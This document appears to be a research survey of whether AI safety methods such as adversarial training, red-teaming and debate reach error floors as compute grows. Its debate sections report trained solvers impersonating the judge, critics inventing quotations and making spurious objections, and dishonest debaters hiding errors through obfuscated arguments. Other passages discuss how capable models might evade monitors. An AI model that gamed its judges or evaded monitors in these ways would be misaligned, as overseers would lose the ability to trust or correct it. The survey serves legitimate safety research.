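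Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, to argue that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A single exception among trillions of prompts would make this true, so the failure rate could still be extremely low. But attackers don't pick prompts at random, so the rarity of exceptions protects a model only if they are also hard to find.

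The balance between attack and defence depends on how fast the compute needed to find failures grows compared with the compute needed to prevent them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that when developers doubled the compute for adversarial training of a model of a given size, attackers could keep a 2% success rate with less than double their previous compute. But larger models shifted the balance towards defence. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

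### What would show a true residue

To find a floor in adversarial training, researchers would have to vary the strength of the attacker and the amount of training separately. For each amount of training, they would train a new attacker against the finished model, because an old attacker may have learned only weaknesses that training has since fixed. They would run each attacker until more compute produced almost no new successful attacks. If attack success stopped falling as training compute grew, and this happened with several independently developed attackers, the floor would probably be real. Researchers would also have to check the remaining successes for grading errors.

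Reporting the number of attempts and successes for each scenario would also show whether a 4% average came from a few scenarios with high success rates or a small risk in every scenario.

Two separate red teams can estimate how many weaknesses both have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 60 weaknesses, another finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found three-quarters of the weaknesses on the second team's list. If it also found three-quarters of all weaknesses, there are 80 in total, and the teams have missed ten. The estimate would be too low if both teams searched in similar ways and so missed the same things, so a human team and an automated red-teamer would be a better pair than two copies of GPT-Red.

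In a test with ten tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept progressing, which suggests that a fixed attacker has an error floor that more search compute does not remove. Training the attacker against a varied group of defenders lowered that floor. No experiment has yet established a floor that remains as adversarial training compute increases. The rate of about 4% for GPT-5.6 applies to one attacker in one set of scenarios, and a stronger attacker would probably do better. Training against stronger and more varied attackers is the most direct way to lower that rate, and combining several safeguards may also help.

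## Debate experiments with a weaker judge

Debate is meant to supervise systems that are better at the task than their overseers, so the judge is usually weaker than the debaters. The result depends on this judge's verdict, whereas in red-teaming a developer can count the attacks that work. It is therefore an open question whether the judge's errors keep shrinking with stronger debaters, more rounds or longer training.

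Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They found that AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found little or no gain over the judge answering alone when no source text was hidden. Using three rounds instead of one made no significant difference, and stronger debaters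 helped only modestly. Few of these experiments trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which did, reports a gain of 4 percentage points.

### Google DeepMind's training study

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model, and measured how often that model solved new mathematics problems. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both the solver and the critic. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Each debate had four steps:

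1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

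Training improved the model as both solver and critic while the judge stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response, so the critic matters only for what the solver learns from facing it.

The team compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

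| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers, or about 45%. That share is quite uncertain because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. If the single run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

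Most of the error that remained under debate probably did not come from the judge. The model trained on true answers still got 22.7% of new problems wrong, compared with 25.3% under debate, so mistaken verdicts might account for only 2.6 points of the error. This estimate is rough because that model also overfitted its training problems more than the others did.

#### Why stability mattered more than the peak

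Kenton and colleagues consider the higher peak less important than what happened after it. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell because of overoptimisation, and a developer could not locate the peak without the true answers. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak, so stopping at the right moment mattered much less.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer with a critic. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, fell steadily without a critic but held stable for much longer with one.

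The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not impersonate anyone late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

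Accuracy could stay steady even if the solver and critic both kept improving at the same rate. To check for this, the team matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later solvers beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics beat earlier ones until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. The team does not know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with true answers.

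#### An extra round for a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge sooner. A critique improved both the reliability of the verdicts and accuracy on new problems, and adding a rebuttal from the solver improved both further. With the rebuttal, the solver trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone.

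In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal did not help the standard judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable. More rounds can therefore make up for some weakness in a judge, but the benefit depends on how weak the judge is.

Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solvers' rebuttals were also poorly argued, with capital letters and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw them.

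#### Why critics needed word limits

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its argument to a finished solution, while the solver must prepare for any objection.

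The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, without restricting the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so limiting length to protect the judge from manipulation can also prevent the critic from explaining a real mistake.

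Telling the critic to be honest did not work. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned a reward only when the judge ruled against the solver.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by another team, which used an easier set of mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy still rose. This can happen because a judge that rejects too many correct solutions may still reject wrong ones more often, which is enough for the solver to learn something. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led that team to restrict how much the model could reason.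 The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but they do show that rising solver accuracy doesn't mean the judge is reliable.

### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some judges and not others, without doing any training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was allowed to agree with the solution, so it had no incentive to invent mistakes.

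Judges were scored with macro-F1, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100. It averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the solver defends its own solution and nobody criticises it. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains halved to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which is compatible with no effect.

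Two conditions separated the pairings:

- **The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.** In the two pairings without gains, critic and judge were about equally good at this.
- **The judge checked the critic's claims.** In the pairings with gains, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed after full debates. In the other two, adding a critic made judges check less. The rate fell from 82% to 31% in one and from 67% to 53% in the other, as the judges summarised the critic's view instead of testing it.

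Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

The 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. The table shows macro-F1 as the judge sees more of the debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and critique | With rebuttals |
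|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
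| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by 0.05 in the eighth. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, but 0.682 after the solver had defended that solution at length. The update counts this case as a success for debate because it uses the lower score as the baseline. Compared with the higher score, debate only avoided the harm done by the one-sided defence.

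In a comment on the update, another researcher objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because debate makes judges approve and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, and debate's gains over consultancy remained. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the gain was 14.3 points.

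It is less clear how much checking the successful judges did. In the three successful pairings of the original study, judges who saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic, as they would have if they had adopted its opinion. The update also reports that for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, a judge with a good critic would improve only as fast as the critic does, and it would have little protection against a deliberately misleading critic.

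#### Stronger critics

Researchers also disagree about whether a critic has to train at all. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the pressure of training with best-of-n sampling, using the judge to score the samples. It collected 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, for some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. This let the group increase the pressure on one role while holding the others fixed.

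On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding one ordinary critique removed this effect. But selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy. A rebuttal round helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that critics not trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests, too few to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics. The group also suggests that stronger critics might help only under more pressure than its sampling applied. A solver that trains for thousands of steps has far more chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks.

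### Letting the debaters agree

If judges struggle to decide between two skilled opponents, the opponents could try to settle the question first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 cases in which two strong models had given different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. In the debate version, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for exactly where they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

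| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50%, so on average these debates gave no useful information about which model was right. Separate arguments without any exchange were more helpful.

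The collaborative version worked mainly by taking the decision away from the judge. When the two models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always choosing the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have done slightly better than the collaborative version, at 64.6%. The collaborative version's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. In one comparison, it led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones.

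Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. Two models that shared a mistake, or a reason to deceive, could agree on a wrong answer, and these judges would almost certainly have accepted it. The method can lower the error from a judge's weakness, but it replaces that error with the error of the models under supervision.

### Human and AI judges

Most of these experiments use AI judges to stand in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges, using debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading each debate. About half of the 507 human participants began with a mistaken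 belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate made human judges more accurate, but consultancy did not. Some AI judges improved and others got worse, although Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, lost enough accuracy to end up slightly below random guessing.

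The comparison between human and AI judges is less straightforward than the paper's title implies, because most of the AI judges started with the right answer. Debate therefore had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to start with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, a clear gain but a smaller one than for humans. Human judges were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate.

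Expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven members did not significantly improve final accuracy. Among human judges, votes weighted by confidence did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Shared mistakes probably limit the benefit of adding judges, as they do with ensembles of reward models, because a persuasive false argument can mislead many judges at once.

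### What levels off

Adding debate rounds shows the clearest plateau. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one critique gave almost all of the benefit, and DeepMind's standard judge did as well without a rebuttal as with one. But DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from a second exchange, so when extra rounds stop helping depends on the judge and the task. None of these studies tried long debates that break a problem into small steps, where extra rounds could be more useful.

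A critique can't add much once the judge is as good at spotting errors as the critic is. A developer can fix this by using a better critic, if one exists.

The judge's ability to use arguments is the harder problem to fix, and the best evidence comes from a side experiment in which Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics in two ways. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but those rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic could therefore learn to recognise more errors than it could get the judge to accept. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from, and they warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable. Even so, the result suggests that the judge was more likely than the critic to be the bottleneck in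 that study. A better judge might not remove the limit entirely, since some arguments may take too much work for any judge to check.

### An experiment that could show a floor

The remaining 2.6-point gap in DeepMind's experiment was measured with one standard judge, so it can't yet be called an error floor in judge strength. With a stronger judge, the gap might shrink to zero or level off at 2 points. The experiment also used a weakened judge, but results from two judge strengths can't show whether the curve flattens. The plateau during training is a better candidate for an error floor, because accuracy stopped rising while training continued. It could still depend on settings such as the learning rate, which the team had cut to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

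An experiment on judge strength could work as follows:

1. Choose six judges from one model family that span at least a thousandfold range of training compute. Use the same solver, critic and problems with each.
2. With each judge, train the solver without a critic, with a critique, and with a critique and a rebuttal. Repeat every run three times. With three further runs on the true answers, that makes 57.
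3. Train until accuracy stops changing, and measure the gap to the true-answer runs at the end. Peak accuracy would flatter methods that collapse later.
4. Fit the gap against judge compute with formulas that include a floor and formulas that don't, leaving out the strongest judge. Then test which formula predicts that judge's result.
5. Repeat part of the experiment with a larger solver and critic, to see whether the gap grows when the debaters improve and the judge does not.

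The test set would have to be large. At an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error of the difference between two models is around 0.6 points on 10,000 problems if their errors are independent. That is just small enough to distinguish a gap of 2.6 points from one of 1.3. Testing every model on the same problems would help.

Two more comparisons would locate the cause of the gap. If using a critic trained on true answers left the gap unchanged, the critic would not be the limit. If training the judge to evaluate debates closed the gap, the limit would be how the judge uses arguments. Arcadia Alignment's sampling method could serve as a pilot, but it is also expensive, at about $500 per problem for the debaters' responses alone.

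With a fixed judge, the error in debate appears to reach a floor as rounds are added, often after a single critique, and also as training continues. Several experiments with short debates support the first finding, and one set of training runs on mathematics problems supports the second. No one has yet measured such a floor as judges get stronger. The most promising way to lower the error is to use judges that test a critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the meantime, the critic's output needs to be limited so that training does not make the error worse.

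## Debate in theory and arguments that cannot be checked

Experiments can test debate only with today's models, so researchers have used the theory of computation to study what debate could achieve with ideal debaters and what could go wrong with realistic ones.

### The 2018 result

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They argued that a judge can settle a huge question by checking one small part of it, as long as the debaters choose that part well. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Nobody could check that many numbers one by one, but a debate could settle the claim:

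1. Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range. The judge checks that the halves add up.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. The second debater, Bob, picks a wrong half.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a wrong part.
4. After 300 splits, one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime, which takes a computer very little time.

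If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob can't win whichever half he picks, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with optimal debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs.

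To play optimally, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the fastest counting method the paper cites would need roughly 2^150 steps, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy, and called their hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest "far from a solid argument". In practice, they relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

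### Obfuscated arguments

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano challenged that claim in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which.

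If Bob guesses, he has about a one in ten chance of picking the right range, which Alice then divides into ten smaller ones. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is roughly 1 in 10^300. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so lying takes her almost no computation.

This example works only while factoring remains hard. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that numbers with 2,048 or more binary digits are still secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes rumours of a much faster method but gives no evidence for one.

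A breakthrough in factoring would not solve the wider problem. Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring argument would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves little. They also gave a recipe for defending any false claim F:

1. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can tell is true or false.
2. She claims that A is true, and that F is true if A is. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim fails, and if A is true, the second fails because F is false.
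3. She supports both claims in a similar way with further uncertain statements. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false.

After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would miss the false one 99.99% of the time.

A true conclusion can also depend on a million steps. A dishonest Bob could then say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it, which is what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases, since nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. The judge must therefore either accept long arguments in which nobody finds a flaw, which lets false ones through, or reject them all, including the true ones.

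The honest arguments about physics were also long and fragile. Two of them had reached about 30 steps before they were half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. But Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how often obfuscation would work outside their experiments.

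### Why more compute does not remove the problem

Obfuscation does not create a strict error floor for one fixed question, because enough compute would let Bob factor x, and with unlimited compute the 2018 theorem applies. A floor can still appear because Alice chooses the argument. She needs statements slightly too hard for both debaters, so if both get a thousand times more compute, she can pick harder ones. The share of false claims she can defend might then stay the same however capable the debaters become.

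Giving the judge more time doesn't help much either. Alice has to write out only the parts of the argument that the debate reaches, so another round of splitting adds little work for her but doubles the number of places where the error could be.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed a protocol that does this and proved that an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person can check may be too long for an AI model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

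### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed another solution in 2025. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few smaller claims. She also says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
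3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false among the new claims.
4. A program draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the question that Alice split. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 2 with that claim.
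6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% probability of being true. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random, says that 90% is too low, and the judge settles it at once. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is, so hiding the error from Bob no longer helps her if she can't find it either.

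#### What the proof guarantees

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on how stable her argument is. An argument has stability constant ρ if changing each smaller claim's chance of being true by at most ε changes the main claim's chance by at most ρε. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob in a late mistake makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d rounds of splitting. First, if Alice can answer every smaller claim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob limits her average earnings to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The developer can make η as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. Alice therefore earns most by answering correctly.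 The second result doesn't require stability, so it also holds for obfuscated arguments.

The bound on Bob's size quickly becomes very large. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, honesty earns Alice as little as 1/4,096 per debate, so η has to be smaller than that. The bound grows with 1/η², which is then at least about 17 million. It also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per split, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Bob might be much smaller in practice, since this is only an upper bound.

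The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so developers could not run it and would have to rely on training to find him. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. The original 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The researchers who found and fixed the mistake are now coauthors.

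### How plausible stability is

A stable argument needs redundant evidence. Suppose a drug is judged effective if most studies of it are favourable, and two-thirds are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is overturned at most 4% of the time, even if the mistakes happen together. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion worthless.

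The last column of the table shows ρ^5, which is roughly how many five-round debates it takes to catch a lie.

| Type of argument | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of studies, with two-thirds in favour | 4 | 1,024 |
| Majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 50 | 312.5 million |
| Proof with 100 steps, all necessary | 100 | 10 billion |

The condition is therefore plausible for questions that many independent pieces of evidence can answer, such as whether a drug works. It is much less plausible for claims that something contains no flaw, such as the claim that a program has no backdoor, because a single hidden backdoor makes that claim false however safe the rest of the program is. Many safety questions have this form. Overlapping tests could make an argument about a program more stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of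 a debate. They leave open how many real questions have stable arguments.

Prover-estimator debate tends to reject true claims that have no stable argument, in exchange for a lower risk of accepting false claims. Rejecting a true claim is usually the safer mistake, but it would limit what developers could use debate for.

### A limit that applies to many protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most. In the drug example, suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies are favourable when at most half are. At least a quarter of the studies she lists as favourable must then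 be wrongly listed, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those, even if he doesn't know which they are.

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises that probability. This bound holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

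Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from people's answers to questions. With ρ = 50 and five rounds, a checker would need at least 250 million human judgements to be right 90% of the time. With one million, it could be right at most 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance. More computing power for the debaters would not raise this limit, so a fixed number of human judgements sets an error floor.

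The proof assumes that nobody could predict an answer without asking. Real models have already learned much about what people believe, and could use that knowledge to look for errors where they are most likely. Li and colleagues say that progress beyond their limit would require dropping this assumption, but they don't know how to do so in a protocol with guarantees.

Debate usually relies on one of the two debaters arguing for the truth, but changing the method can remove this assumption. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a single, possibly dishonest model, which the checker can repeatedly return to a saved state. The model can't adjust its answers to fit one another because it has no memory of the others. In one test, the checker verified computations with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier by making about 76 calls itself.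 But the method works only if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result, which is again a form of stability. It also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not reset.

### Mistakes while learning to debate

These results mostly concern how debaters should play once they know what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters learn what will convince the judge. In each round, a proposer answers a question and argues for the answer, a responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. The paper counts how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

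If the two debaters cooperate, a quantity called the debate learning dimension gives the exact limit on mistakes during training. It is the number of mistakes that even the best fixed strategy can't avoid when faced with the hardest questions and verdicts consistent with some possible judge. If the dimension is five, that strategy makes at most five mistakes however long training lasts, but if it is infinite, there is no such limit.

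Training debaters against each other can go wrong if each one minimises its worst-case loss, meaning the largest number of rounds it could lose. The responder's worst case is a proposer that is right every time and has an argument no reply can defeat. The responder then loses every round whatever it does, so always agreeing with the proposer has the same worst-case loss as any other strategy.

Lechner and colleagues give an example with one repeated yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the weak one leads the judge to accept whichever answer the responder names. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing. It starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument a quarter of the time. If the responder always agrees, the judge then confirms that wrong answer in every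 round. The average over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 250 mistakes.

Regret does not count the rounds that the responder had no chance of winning. By this measure, agreeing with a weak argument is clearly worse than objecting to it, so the responder always objects. The average number of mistakes is then at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. The researchers also prove that the total number of mistakes never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret, so low regret guarantees few mistakes.

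The example is better evidence about the worst-case criterion than about ordinary training. Objecting sometimes wins and never does worse than agreeing, so a responder that learned from its average reward would probably learn to object. Minimising worst-case regret isn't always enough, either. In another example, opposed debaters that do this can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

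Judge errors may be a more serious problem. If k verdicts are wrong and the debate learning dimension is d, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to k·d. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k errors, the number of mistakes beyond k becomes small relative to k as k grows. A judge who gets a constant share of verdicts wrong could therefore create an error floor well above that share, and longer training would not remove it. Lechner and colleagues prove the k·d growth for specially constructed sets of judges, so it may not apply to typical ones.

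Theory establishes error floors for particular debate protocols under stated assumptions, but not for debate in general. The clearest result is that when an argument is unstable and the number of human judgements is fixed, some error remains however much compute the debaters have. The proof treats human judgement as unpredictable. Worked examples and a small number of debates between people suggest that obfuscated arguments create a similar floor for the original protocol. Arguments with more redundant evidence could lower both floors, as could machine-checked proofs for steps that allow no error.

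## What error floors do to safety plans that rely on scaling

Several AI developers plan to make their systems safer partly by using more compute on safety methods. An error floor doesn't ruin such a plan if it is below the failure rate the plan can tolerate. The tolerable rate depends on whether people can correct mistakes, whether anyone is searching for them, and how many steps have to go right.

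### The case for safety methods that scale

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight. The same reasoning may apply to safety. AI systems become more capable as developers scale them, so a safety method that never changes will eventually fall behind, while one that turns extra compute into extra safety has a chance of keeping up.

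Stephen McAleer, another AI researcher, applies this argument to models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Brown (2025) presented the case on McAleer's behalf in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. McAleer thinks two approaches that use less compute will fail. A short round of alignment training at the end may teach a model to behave well only on tasks that look like alignment training. Small, trusted monitors may work for a while, but more capable models will eventually evade them.

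McAleer therefore wants developers to do alignment work throughout reinforcement learning. One proposal is to train a grader to recognise cheating while a second model searches for cheating that the grader misses. Another is to build scalable oversight, such as debate, into training.

Brown disagreed about monitors, because detecting bad behaviour may be easier than doing the work being monitored, so a weaker model could still monitor a stronger one. Brown also pointed out that training the grader requires known correct answers. The grader might become very reliable on tasks that have them and stay unreliable on the rest.

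McAleer's argument is a good reason to prefer methods that improve with compute, but it doesn't show that they improve enough to be safe. A method whose error floor is too high would be unsafe even with unlimited compute. The term "scalable oversight" can also mislead. It means that weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems, which doesn't imply that the supervision gets more reliable with more compute.

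### What developers expect to improve

Developers are relying on several quantities to improve with scale.

| Approach | Developer | What should improve with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | OpenAI | How much of a model's thinking monitors can check |
| Alignment training | OpenAI | How well good behaviour carries over to new situations |
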